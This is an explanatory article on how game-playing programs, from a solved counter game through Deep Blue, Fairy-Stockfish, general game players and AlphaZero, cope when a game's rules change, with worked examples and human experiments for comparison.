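# Why game-playing AI breaks when the rules change slightly

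## What a rule change does to a game-playing program

A game-playing program takes a position in a game and returns a move. Some are stronger than the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the leading Go players in 2016. Each played one game under one set of rules. People who are told of a small rule change usually keep playing, but a common observation is that such a change can leave these programs playing badly, illegally, or not at all. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* repeats this observation about programs for present-day systems.

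How badly a program breaks when the rules change depends on which parts of it encode the rules. People also vary in how well they cope, depending on what they had learned. A game small enough to solve on paper can show this.

### The parts of a game

The rules of a game fix four things: the starting position, the legal moves in each position, the effect of each move, and the goal, which includes when the game ends and who wins. Björnsson (2012), in *Learning Rules of Simplified Boardgames by Observing*, gives nearly the same list for the rule descriptions that researchers give to general game-playing programs. Genesereth, Love and Pell (2005), in *General Game Playing*, start their formal model from a finite set of states, including an initial state. A rule change is a change to any of the four parts, and a variant is a familiar game with one or a few rule changes.

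In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The University of Maryland's course handout *NIM Games* solves this game backwards from the end. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, the player to move loses, because any move leaves one, two or three. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can leave four and win. The pattern repeats for larger piles, so the winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four.

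A player who knows the reason behind the pattern doesn't need to work backwards. When the opponent takes *k* counters, the player takes 4 − *k*. (The New Zealand teaching site nzmaths states the strategy in this form.) Together the two moves remove exactly four counters, so a pile that starts as a multiple of 4 is a multiple of 4 again after each pair of moves, until it is empty on the opponent's turn.

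### How programs choose a move

A player's policy is whatever it uses to turn a position into a move. For the counter game, this could be a written rule ("divide the pile by 4 and take the remainder"), a table listing how many counters to take for each pile size, or a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers.

Search means working out the consequences of possible moves from the rules before choosing one. The program tries each legal move, then each reply to it, and so on, and picks a move from which it can force a win. A pile of 18 counters can be emptied in 35,890 different ways when each take is one to three, and a computer can check them all in a moment. Chess has far too many continuations to check, so a chess program stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a formula or network that estimates how good a position is without playing it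 out. An evaluation function for the counter game might score every multiple of 4 as lost for the player to move and every other pile as won.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to reward become more likely. A program could keep a number for every combination of pile size and move, raise the numbers for moves it made in games it won, and lower those for moves it made in games it lost. In self-play, the program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The program doesn't need to be taught about multiples of 4, and its finished table contains a good move for each pile size but not the idea of multiples of 4.

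A short winning rule isn't necessarily easy to learn, either. In Nim, the older game the handout is named after, a player may take any number of counters from one of several piles. To play perfectly, a player writes the pile sizes in binary, adds them column by column without carrying, and moves to leave a total of zero. Yet Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, found that learning in the style of AlphaZero got worse as the Nim boards grew. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached championship strength in chess and Go through self-play. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) adds, on theoretical grounds, that training may not find the right computation even when a network of a given type could represent it. A trained program can therefore lack the general rule even before anyone changes the game.

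### One more counter

If players can take one to four counters and everything else stays the same, the winning rule is now to leave a multiple of 5, by the same argument as before.

Suppose a player using the old rule faces 18 counters. The player takes 2, leaving 16, and the opponent takes 1, leaving 15. The player takes 3, leaving 12, and the opponent takes 2, leaving 10. The player takes 2, leaving 8, and the opponent takes 3, leaving 5. The player then takes 1, leaving 4, which used to guarantee a win, but the opponent now takes all four. The player could have won by taking 3 at the start.

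The old rule fails at most winnable piles, not just at 18. The old and new patterns together repeat every 20 pile sizes, and each run of 20 has 16 winnable piles, all except the multiples of 5. The old rule gives no advice on multiples of 4, so assume the program takes 1 there. It then makes the winning move in 4 of the 16 winnable piles (1, 2, 3 and 16 in the first run). A player picking at random among the four possible takes would also be right about one time in four. The program played perfectly under the old rules and now does no better than chance, but its moves are all still legal, so it doesn't crash and a referee would have no reason to object.

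Playing legally and playing well can come apart in other ways too, depending on which part of the rules changes. The table shows how often the old rule still makes a winning move when one is available, next to a random choice among the legal takes. (The random figures are for piles large enough to permit every take.)

| Part changed | New rule | What to leave | Old rule right | Random choice right |
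|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 counters, not 21 | a multiple of 4 | always | 1 in 3 |
| Legal moves | take 1 to 4 | a multiple of 5 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Legal moves | take 1 or 2 | a multiple of 3 | 3 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| Effect of a move | whoever takes 3 puts one back | a multiple of 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Goal | whoever takes the last counter loses | one more than a multiple of 4 | never | 1 in 3 |

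With a limit of two, the old rule calls for an illegal take of three at every fourth pile size. The changed goal does the most harm even though it alters no legal moves, so the size of a rule change is a poor guide to the damage it does. Lecture notes from NYU show that the losing piles become 1, 5, 9 and so on under the new goal. A player who keeps leaving 4, 8 or 12 gives the opponent a winning position every time, which is much worse than chance.

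Rewording the rules, by contrast, changes none of the four parts. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports on language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, playing Nim under three disguised descriptions. The strongest models played perfectly or nearly so under all three. Most models usually identified the game as Nim in their reasoning, so they may have recalled the known strategy. But under one disguise, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim in only 75.7% and 71.3% of cases and still played almost perfectly. This is good evidence of robustness to wording, but it doesn't show how the same models would play if the rules of Nim changed.

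### Four players facing the same change

Go back to the limit of four counters and compare four players.

Somebody only has to replace a 4 with a 5 to correct the hand-written rule. But they must know that 5 is the right number, and nothing in the program helps them work that out.

The learned table does worse. For piles of up to 20 under the old limit, it has 57 entries, one for each combination of pile and take, and 15 of them are winning takes. After the change, 12 of those 15 lose, and the only three that still win are the ones that empty the pile. On multiples of 4 every take used to lose, so which take the table rates highest there depends on how training happened to go. Depending on those ratings, the program makes the winning move in 3 to 6 of the 16 winnable piles. More practice alone would not fix this, because the only winning take at piles of 4, 9, 14 and 19 is four, and the table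 cannot record a take of four until a programmer adds 17 new entries. The program then has to play more games, since the ratings of its old takes fall only after those takes lose.

If the maximum number of counters a player can take is a parameter of a search program, only that setting has to change. The program then plays perfectly from its first move, without any learning. The number of ways to play out 18 counters rises from 35,890 to 76,424, so a program that tries them all does roughly twice as much computing.

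This depends on searching to the end of the game. Suppose the program looks ahead only one move and one reply, then applies the evaluation function from the old game. From 18 counters, every move looks lost, because an opponent who may take up to four can always reach a multiple of 4. The old limit was built into both the list of legal moves and, less visibly, the evaluation function, but the new setting corrected only the list of moves. Chess programs combine search and evaluation in the same way, so the complication is not artificial.

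The last player is a person who knows why the rule works. If the maximum take is *M*, the person answers a take of *k* with *M* + 1 − *k*, because *M* + 1 is the only total that the replying player can always complete. With a total of *M*, an opponent could take *M* and the reply would have to be 0; with a total of *M* + 2, an opponent could take 1 and the reply would have to be *M* + 1, which is over the limit. The person can therefore play the new game by the same method, with *M* = 4. Someone who has only memorised "leave a multiple of 4" is in the same position as the hand-written rule.

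Economists have run almost exactly this experiment with people. In *Experience and insight in the Race game*, Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010) had pairs of players push a marker along a track. Players first moved it one to three places at a time to reach position 15, then one to four places at a time to reach position 17. These games are equivalent to a pile of 14 and then a pile of 16. The paper separates a strategy, here the list of positions to aim for, from a rule, the method of counting back from the end that produces the list in any such game. The strategy fails after the change, but the rule still works.

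Seventy-two people played the first game 20 times, and in the last round they made one error in 145 moves from winning positions. Fifty-two of them then played the second game after hearing its new rules. In the first five rounds they made errors on 19.5% of their moves from winning positions and on 32.6% of opening moves. Random opening moves would be wrong 75% of the time. (The paper prints 25%, which is the chance of being right.) Gneezy and colleagues report no errors after the sixth round. As a group, people did not adapt at once, but they recovered quickly and did far better than the old rule would have done.

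Hawes, Vostroknutov and Rustichini (2012), in *Experience and Abstract Reasoning in Learning Backward Induction*, reanalysed the same data and found that only 20 players got through the second game without a mistake. They write "out of 72", but only 52 people played that game, so the share is about 38%, not 28%. They conclude that most players had probably not worked out the full method during the first 20 rounds. A single error could be a slip, but near-perfect play in the first game was evidently a poor sign that a player understood why the moves worked.

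Chess players have similar trouble with a simple counting game. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, recruited 206 chess players, including 26 grandmasters, for a race to 100 in which two players take turns adding a number to a running total. When players could add 1 to 9, the winning totals to hit were 10, 20, 30 and so on, and in 57.3% of pairs one player hit 10 and kept control. When they could add 1 to 10, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on, and only 12.6% of pairs solved the game at the first opportunity.

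Nobody had taught these players the solution, so this tests finding the rule more than carrying it over. Some carryover still appears in the data. Pairs who had already played the 1-to-9 version solved the other version by the total of 12 nearly 30% of the time, about twice as often as pairs who had not. Levitt and colleagues suggest that round numbers make the pattern easy to spot. If so, a player can learn to hit the tens without asking why, and that knowledge is no use when the limit changes.

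### What "rebuilding" means and what to measure

People often say that a program must be "rebuilt" after a rule change, but this can mean recoding, retuning or retraining, which take very different amounts of work. Recoding means that a programmer changes the program itself, for instance by adding a move it could not represent. Retuning keeps the program's structure and adjusts the numbers in it, typically the weights in an evaluation function. Retraining means more practice under the new rules. The learned table needs recoding and then retraining. The program that searches to the end of the game needs none of the three, because it already takes the limit as an input.

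Two measurements distinguish these cases. Zero-shot performance is how well a player does on the changed game before practicing it. Adaptation effort is the number of games, the computing time or the programming work needed to regain the old level. Either measurement alone is misleading. The hand-written rule has very poor zero-shot performance, but changing one digit fixes it. Adaptation effort is also hard to compare across programs, because there is no agreed way to weigh a programmer's afternoon against a million games of self-play.

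*Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) reports both measurements for Monopoly. The researchers trained two programs by reinforcement learning against a hand-written opponent, then raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut some rents to zero. Both programs' win rates fell from about 48% to about 25%. With further training both recovered to about 50%, but the program that also kept an explicit network of facts about the game did so in markedly fewer steps, a difference that zero-shot performance alone would not have shown. The paper also says that house rules seldom trouble human players much, which is plausible, but it offers no data on people.

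It also matters whether the player is told about a rule change (an announced change) or has to notice it from play (an unannounced one). Peng and colleagues built their system for unannounced changes, which it must detect before it can adapt. In a separate test on versions of Monopoly that another team had altered in secret, the system detected 73.8% of the changes and raised no false alarms.

In the counter game, an unannounced rise in the limit can be detected only when somebody takes four. Two programs using the old table could play each other forever without detecting it, whereas a lowered limit would become apparent the first time a take of three was rejected. (A program that fails against an unfamiliar opponent under unchanged rules has a different weakness.) The players in the race game were told the new rules before they started, while the Monopoly system had to discover them. When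 a person has been told the new rules and a program has not, the difference in their results may be due as much to that information as to the player.

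## Hand-written chess engines and programs that read the rules first

A chess engine is the part of a chess program that chooses the moves. It holds the rules in many more places than the counter-game program did, and a programmer who corrects one place can easily miss another.

### Where Deep Blue kept the rules of chess

Deep Blue is an extreme case, because its designers built much of chess into hardware. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes 480 purpose-built chips that together examined about 200 million positions a second. When Deep Blue searched twelve moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, ordinary processors handled the first eight and the chips handled the last four.

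The move generator lists the moves available in a position. On the chip it is a grid of 64 circuits, one for each square, and each circuit sends signals along the lines on which its piece attacks. Squares on the third row have extra wiring for the pawn's opening two-square advance. Each circuit stores its square's contents as a four-bit code. Four bits give 16 codes, and chess needs 13 (six kinds of piece in two colours, plus an empty square). The chip could therefore store a new kind of piece, but it would have no wiring to generate that piece's moves.

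The evaluation function depends on the rules in less obvious ways. It adds up values for the pieces and for features such as pawn structure, trapped pieces and king safety. Before a player has castled (a special move in which the king and a rook move together), the chip computes three king safety scores, one for castling to each side and one for staying in the center. It then blends them according to how easy castling would be. If castling were abolished, two of the three scores would be for a move that was no longer legal.

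Some of the rules are built into the search itself. Deep Blue used a version of alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a single reply that refutes it. For example, if a move loses the queen for nothing, the opponent's other replies don't matter. This saves a great deal of work when the engine examines good moves first, but Hsu notes that it saves nothing when the worst moves come first. Deep Blue's chip therefore starts with captures of the most valuable piece by the least valuable attacker. In a variant where the goal is to lose all one's pieces, that order would often be close to backwards, so even with a corrected evaluation function, the engine would search far less deeply in the same time.

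Engines also use stored knowledge. An opening book lists prepared replies for the first moves, so it depends on the starting position. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements, and an ordinary book is useful for only one of them. Endgame tables list the results of positions with few pieces left. A program has worked out these results backwards from the end of the game, as with the piles of counters.

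Software could adjust the weights of Deep Blue's positional features, and the team did so between games in the 1997 match, but the wiring and the read-only endgame tables were permanent. Hsu had also provided a connection for an external circuit that could recognise new features and modify the chip's operation, but the team never used it in the match. He ends by suggesting that the engineers' skills, rather than the machine itself, could be used to master other games, with shogi (Japanese chess) a prime candidate.

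### When stalemate becomes a win

A player is in stalemate when it is their turn, their king is not under attack, and they have no legal move. In standard chess the game is then a draw. Suppose instead that the player who delivers stalemate wins, while the pieces, their moves and the starting position stay the same. The Chess Variant Pages' *The Rules* lists shogi and xiangqi (Chinese chess) among the games that have this rule.

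The new rule affects even the ending of king and pawn against king. If the pawn reaches the far side of the board, it becomes a queen, which is enough to win, so the lone king tries to block or capture it. Chess players name squares by a letter for the column, a to h, and a number for the row, 1 to 8. Suppose White's king is on d6, White's pawn is on e6 and Black's king is on d8, with White to move. White pushes the pawn to e7, giving check, and Black's king steps to e8, in front of the pawn. White must now move the king, and only e6 keeps the pawn protected, but that leaves Black with no legal move. The position is a draw in standard chess and a win for White under the new rule.

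The change also affects earlier positions. If White is to move with the king on d5 and the pawn on e5, and Black's king is on e7, correct defence leads to that stalemate, so the position changes from a draw to a win.

Deep Blue's largest endgame table covered this ending and recorded whether the side with the pawn wins. Under the new rule, every win recorded in such a table is still a win, so only the other entries can become wrong. A winning method in standard chess never reaches stalemate, because that would end the game in a draw. The new rule does not change which moves are legal, so the same method still wins.

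Those entries no longer all mean the same thing, however. Some become wins, as above. Others remain draws, because Black can take the pawn and two bare kings can never stalemate each other. A few become losses for the side with the extra pawn. For example, if White has a king on a8 and a pawn on a7, Black's king is on c7, and it is White's move, White's king is trapped behind its own pawn. White is stalemated, so the lone king wins. A table that stores only yes or no cannot record this, so it needs a third value as well as new entries.

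The search code needs only a small correction. When the player to move has no legal move and is not in check, the engine must return a loss for that player instead of a draw. But an engine with only this correction would still misplay the first example. When it reached the position with the king on d6, it would look up the old table, find "not a win" and stop searching three moves before the stalemate, so the corrected code would never run.

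Several evaluation terms also become inaccurate, and a programmer has to check them one by one. An extra pawn is worth more than before because more endings with one extra pawn are wins, so an engine with the old values would be too willing to enter such endings a pawn down. Engines usually score king and bishop against king as an automatic draw because that material cannot produce checkmate. It can produce stalemate, however, so the automatic draw is no longer safe. Hsu describes circuits that recognise likely draws and simple fortresses, positions that the weaker side can hold indefinitely. Some fortresses work only because the attacker's last step would be stalemate.

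Other parts need no changes. The move generator is correct, and so is the circuit that detects when a pawn can outrun the enemy king, because the outcome of that race depends only on distances. The opening book still contains legal and probably sensible moves.

The null move, a shortcut in many chess engines, is a harder case. The engine lets a player skip a turn and checks whether the position is still good for that player. If it is, the engine assumes that a real move would be at least as good and searches no further. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes things worse. With White's king on e5, White's pawn on e4 and Black's king on e7, Black to move loses in standard chess but could draw if passing were legal. For this reason, programmers commonly switch the shortcut off when a player has only a king and pawns.

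Under the new stalemate rule, White wins that position whoever moves first, so passing would no longer save Black and the shortcut would do no harm there. But the shortcut could do more harm in other positions, because running out of moves now loses the game. A programmer would have to test the engine again to find out which effect is larger.

An ordinary modern computer can rebuild the table for this ending almost at once, after recomputing the endings that arise when the pawn promotes. The pawn can stand on 48 squares and each king on 64, and either player can be to move, which gives 393,216 combinations before illegal ones are removed. Deep Blue stored the same table in read-only memory, so IBM would have had to make new chips or find a way around the old ones.

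### Stockfish, Fairy-Stockfish and Horde

Stockfish is a free chess engine and one of the strongest in the world. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the official version supports only standard chess, Chess960 and a form of Chess960 in which the two sides can start with different arrangements of pieces. It does not play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate as usual, but Black wins by capturing every pawn.

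Adding a new starting position would not be enough, because an engine for standard chess assumes that each side has a king. It uses the king's square to test whether moves are legal and to score the king's safety. If a programmer made the engine skip these steps for White, it would still misjudge the end of the game. When Black captured the last pawn, White would have no legal moves and would not be in check, so the engine would score Black's victory as stalemate, no better than any other draw.

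Programmers have dealt with this by moving rules out of the code. The Chess Variant Pages' *Fairy-Max* describes an engine by H.G. Muller that loads the way each piece moves from a configuration file, whereas the program it came from had fixed tables. Fairy-Stockfish, an offshoot of Stockfish, takes this much further and supports Horde along with many regional and invented games. Fairy-Stockfish's *Custom Variants* gives an example that replaces the bishops with archbishops, pieces that can move like either a bishop or a knight. Without its comments, the file reads:

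```
[ourtestvariant:chess]
archbishop = a
bishop = -
promotionPieceTypes = nrqa
startFen = rnaqkanr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNAQKANR w KQkq - 0 1
```

The first line names the variant and copies all the rules of chess. The next two add the archbishop and remove the bishop, the fourth lists the pieces that a pawn can become, and the last gives the starting position. The engine loads the file when it runs, so nobody has to edit the program. The stalemate change takes one line, `stalemateValue = loss`, which makes stalemate a loss for the player who cannot move.

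This works for rules that the developers provided for. For other rules, Fairy-Stockfish's *New Variant Cheat Sheet* (2024) tells programmers to break the rule into general settings. Connect Four, for example, needs one setting for dropping pieces from the top and another for the number in a row that wins. The programmer then adds each setting to the code that stores and reads the rules. A new kind of move can also require changes to the functions that generate, check, carry out and undo moves. The new rule therefore requires recoding, but later variants with a similar rule can reuse the setting.

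The evaluation and search need adjusting too. Fairy-Stockfish's *Understanding the code* explains that the engine modifies its piece values to suit the variant's rules, and that its developers changed or switched off some search techniques in variants where those techniques don't work as they do in chess. Programmers have therefore done the kind of checking that the stalemate example required by hand for a whole family of games.

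Fairy-Stockfish's *Playing strength* reports differences in quality of play in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. The table gives some results against Multi-Variant Stockfish, another Stockfish offshoot that supports fewer variants. The last column converts each difference into Fairy-Stockfish's expected score, counting a draw as half a win.

| Game | Main difference from chess | Elo difference | Expected score |
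|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | none | −109 | 35% |
| Crazyhouse | captured pieces return on the captor's side | −84 | 38% |
| Horde | White has pawns and no king | −133 | 32% |
| Atomic | a capture also removes nearby pieces | −268 | 18% |
| Three-check | giving a third check wins | +278 | 83% |
| Extinction | capturing all pieces of one kind wins | +601 | 97% |

In standard chess the two engines do almost the same thing, and the page attributes the loss to speed: the code for unusual pieces and rules makes Fairy-Stockfish less than half as fast. So generality has a price even when nobody uses it. But the more general engine is far ahead in two of these six games, so a longer list of supported rules does not always mean weaker play. (The same page describes the two engines as roughly equal, within 200 points, which its own figures contradict.)

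The page also claims that Fairy-Stockfish usually plays at master level in variants it has never encountered, without any adaptation. That would be remarkable, but the page gives no results for such games. The claim is plausible for variants close to chess, where deep search makes up for a rough evaluation of positions, but much less certain for variants that differ greatly from chess.

All the results in the table used hand-written evaluation, which top engines have now largely abandoned. According to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a page on the chess site Lichess, the project removed its hand-written evaluation in August 2023 because it was about 250 points weaker than a neural network. Fairy-Stockfish can also use neural networks, which add more than 1,000 points in shogi. In xiangqi, however, it remains a few hundred points behind the best specialist engines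 even with a network.

Using a neural network to evaluate positions partly ties the engine to one game again. Fairy-Stockfish's developers offer separate networks for the popular variants because a network's weights encode the values of the game it was trained on, and nobody can correct them by editing a line of code. The engine can play a newly invented variant immediately with its hand-written evaluation, but someone must train a new network to get the strongest play.

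### Who analysed the game?

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Barney Pell argued that a strong chess program was poor evidence that a machine could analyse a game, because the programmer had done the analysis and the program contained only the results. Deep Blue fits this description well. Hsu writes that he didn't need to play chess well himself, only to know whether a feature mattered, and he thanks the grandmaster Joel Benjamin for help with the evaluation function.

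In 1992 Pell proposed a different contest called Metagame. A program would generate new chess-like games, and the competing programs would receive the rules only after their programmers had finished work. Nobody could prepare an opening book or tune piece values for a particular game. Pell also wrote a player, Metagamer, which could play such a game from its rules without further human help.

This removes the programmer's analysis of a single game, but not of the whole class of games. Pell still knew the games would be chess-like, so he could give his program general ideas suited to them, such as that a piece with more available moves is usually worth more. Fairy-Stockfish's settings are a practical version of the same compromise. How impressive a general player is depends a good deal on the range of games it has to handle.

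Stanford University widened the class considerably with a general game playing competition, held every year from 2005 to 2016. Genesereth and colleagues, whose formal model of a game appeared earlier, organised it around the Game Description Language, or GDL. This is a way of writing rules as logical statements that a program can read. The main part of the counter game might look like this:

```
(init (pile 21))
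(allowed 1) (allowed 2) (allowed 3)

(<= (legal ?player (take ?k))
    (true (control ?player))
    (true (pile ?n))
    (allowed ?k)
    (minus ?n ?k ?rest))

(<= (next (pile ?rest))
    (does ?player (take ?k))
    (true (pile ?n))
    (minus ?n ?k ?rest))

(<= terminal (true (pile 0)))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and the arrow means "if". Under the `legal` rule, a player may take *k* counters if it is that player's turn, *k* is an allowed number and the pile is large enough. The `next` rule gives the size of the pile after the move. A complete description also needs lines for the players, the order of turns and the winner. It must define subtraction too, because GDL has no built-in arithmetic.

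In a game's description, the keyword `init` marks the starting position, `legal` the legal moves, `next` their effects, `terminal` the end of the game, and `goal` its result. Adding `(allowed 4)` to the description lets players take four counters without any change to the playing program.

### Playing from the rules alone

A program can follow this description and play legally immediately, but it also needs a way to choose good moves. The winners in 2005 and 2006 automatically built an evaluation function from the rules. CadiaPlayer, by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson of Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It plays many simulated games from the current position to the end, using the rules to find the moves and the winner, and favors the moves that lead to better results. This method needs no evaluation function.

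A game with six counters shows this. If players may take up to three, and both play at random after the first move, then taking one, two or three counters wins 44%, 67% and 50% of the games. Taking two has the highest win rate, and it is the correct move because it leaves a multiple of four. After someone adds `(allowed 4)` to the rules, taking one wins 62.5% and taking any other number wins 50%. The program now chooses to take one, which is again correct because it leaves five. It needs no training, and it has no old evaluation function that could be wrong under the new rule.

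Purely random games are a weak guide when the end is far away. With 11 counters and a limit of four, the right move leads the next best by only about three percentage points. CadiaPlayer therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, which remembers the results of earlier simulations and uses them to steer later ones. At each position that it has already explored, the program picks the move *a* with the highest value of

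*Q*(*a*) + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average result after move *a*, *N* is the number of simulations through the position, *n*(*a*) is how many of them chose *a*, and *C* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried, so that a few unlucky games don't rule out a good move. The program chooses moves this way for both players, using each player's own results, so the simulated opponent also begins to find good replies and the averages move closer to the true value of each move.

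Later systems made the rules easier to write and faster to run. Éric Piette, Cameron Browne and colleagues introduced Ludii in 2020. It builds games from named units called ludemes, which are based on the ideas people use to describe games, so its descriptions are usually easier to read than those in GDL. Its developers wanted to study the history of games, including games no longer played. Researchers have used it to test possible rules for a Roman board game whose original rules are lost, and concluded that it was probably a game in which two players try to block each other. A program that plays moderately well under any rules is more useful for this research than one that plays very well under only one set.

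A program that reads the rules first usually plays moderately well. It spends time interpreting logical statements where a chess engine runs purpose-built code, so it examines far fewer positions. It also starts without the knowledge in a specialist's evaluation function. Random simulations are a poor substitute in chess, where a blunder may lose the game only if the opponent finds one exact reply. AlphaZero later narrowed this gap by learning an evaluation through self-play, but it needed a long period of training for each game.

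The other drawback is that someone must write a complete and correct description of the rules. The original GDL could not express dice or hidden cards, which were added in an extension. Mistakes in a description are harder to notice than limits of the language. If the description of the archbishop variant left out the line about promotion, pawns could never become archbishops, and Fairy-Stockfish would play that slightly different game as well as it could. People can often fill such gaps from their general knowledge of games, which is one reason researchers have also tried giving game descriptions to language models. A program that relies entirely on its description also cannot cope with an unannounced change. If an opponent in the counter game took four counters while the description still set the limit at three, CadiaPlayer's method could not learn the new limit, however many games it simulated.

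## AlphaZero and KataGo: one network per rule set, or one for many

AlphaZero gains the expertise that CadiaPlayer lacked by training a neural network through self-play. But as with Fairy-Stockfish's networks, nobody can correct the weights by hand when a rule changes.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which is its policy, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combine these two outputs with Monte Carlo tree search, the method CadiaPlayer used. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaZero takes the network's value for it instead of playing random moves to the end of the game. The search also favours moves to which the network gives a high probability. At each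 explored position it picks the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *C* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for move *a*, and the other symbols mean the same as in CadiaPlayer's formula. Suppose *C* is 1, the search has run 800 simulations, and untried moves start with an average result of 0. An untried move with a probability of 30% would score about 8.5, so the search would already have tried it. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% scores only 0.03, so the search picks any move with a slightly better average instead. If the network badly underrates a good move, the search may never try it.

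Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *P*(*a*)

where *z* is the actual result of the game, *v* is the network's value for a position in it, and π(*a*) is the share of simulations that the search gave to move *a*. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The search usually chooses better than the network alone, so copying the search improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. For chess this took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised Google chips generating the games and 64 newer ones adjusting the weights. AlphaZero then played 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish and lost none.

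### Where the rules are

The simulator is ordinary code that lists the legal moves, carries them out and recognises the end of the game. AlphaZero uses it in every search, both in training and in matches. A programmer can change its rules as easily as those of any other search program.

The rules also shape the encoding of the network's inputs (positions) and outputs (moves). AlphaZero represents a chess position as a stack of 119 grids. Each of the last eight positions takes up 14 of them, with 12 showing where each side's pieces of each kind stand and two recording repetitions. The other seven grids hold facts such as the right to castle. For every square, the network returns 73 numbers: 56 for straight and diagonal moves, eight for knight moves, and nine for promotions to a piece other than a queen. That makes 4,672 moves across the board. The program sets the probability of every illegal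 move to zero and scales up the rest.

Many rule changes fit this encoding. The archbishop from the Fairy-Stockfish example moves like a bishop or a knight, so all its moves already have a number, and it could take over the bishop's grids. Crazyhouse doesn't fit, because players can put captured pieces back on the board and the chess encoding, unlike the shogi one, has no numbers for those moves. A programmer would have to add them, as with the learned table that had no entry for taking four counters.

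Correcting the simulator and the encoding makes the program play legally, but the network's weights still come from the old game. If stalemate became a win, the search would score an actual stalemate correctly, but the network would still rate the positions before it as draws. For moves that the old rules prohibited, the program discarded the network's output during training, so nothing pushed that output towards a sensible value. AlphaZero also examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its search has fewer chances to make up for bad estimates.

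This helps explain why descriptions of AlphaZero differ so much. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* calls it "a brittle system" that an unfamiliar game would leave "completely flummoxed", which is true of a trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that being both general and strong is possible, and is right about the training method. The Scientific American article also wrongly describes AlphaZero as one model that plays chess, shogi and Go. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game.

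### Nine new kinds of chess

DeepMind later used the method to study rule changes. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine variants of chess, all with the standard board, pieces and starting position. Two variants ban castling, one for the whole game and one for the first ten moves. Another makes stalemate a win, and another lets players capture their own pieces. The other five change how pawns move. One limits pawns to a single square at a time, and the other four each add one option: moving one square backwards, one square sideways, two squares from anywhere ("Torpedo"), or two squares from the second or third row ("Semi-torpedo").

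The researchers did have to deal with one side effect of letting pawns move backward or sideways. In standard chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Pawns only move forward, so they can't keep resetting this count forever. If they can also move backward or sideways, they can reset it indefinitely, and a game might never end. The researchers therefore stopped letting backward and sideways pawn moves reset the count. The fix changed the rules and left the program alone, but a person had to see that it was necessary.

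For each variant, the researchers trained a new network from random weights with the same settings, for one million steps of 4,096 positions each. At the speed of the 2017 chess training on the same hardware, that would take about 13 hours, which fits the paper's remark that the method can simulate decades of human play within a day.

Each network then played 10,000 games against itself at about one second per move and 1,000 at about one minute per move. In every variant, more thinking time led to more draws. Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, no castling and counting stalemate as a win produced the fewest draws at both speeds, while one-square pawns and backward pawns produced the most. At one minute per move, White scored 50.8% in standard chess, 54.0% in Torpedo and 50.1% with backward pawns. Kramnik still considered the stalemate rule a minor change, since a defender can almost always draw without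 relying on stalemate. Stalemates ended 37.2% of the decisive games in that variant, but AlphaZero often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate.

The researchers also estimated each piece's value by fitting a formula that predicts a game's result only from the number of each kind of piece each side has. The table gives some of these values in pawns.

| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
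|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may step back | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may step sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

When stalemate counts as a win, every piece except the pawn is worth fewer pawns than in standard chess, which fits the earlier analysis of pawn endings. Letting pawns move sideways changes the values much more. An engine that kept the standard values would score giving up a knight for two pawns as a loss of about one pawn, when under the variant's values it is a slight gain.

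The policies changed too. With one-square pawns, the new network gave 60% of its probability for the first move to four quiet pawn moves, while the standard network gave them 13%. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the networks gave to the first 20 moves, ten per side, of typical standard openings. On average, the standard network gave each move about 3.4 times as much probability as the sideways-pawn network did. For the stalemate network, the factor was only about 1.14, and even that may partly reflect chance differences between two training runs, since stalemate hardly matters in the opening.

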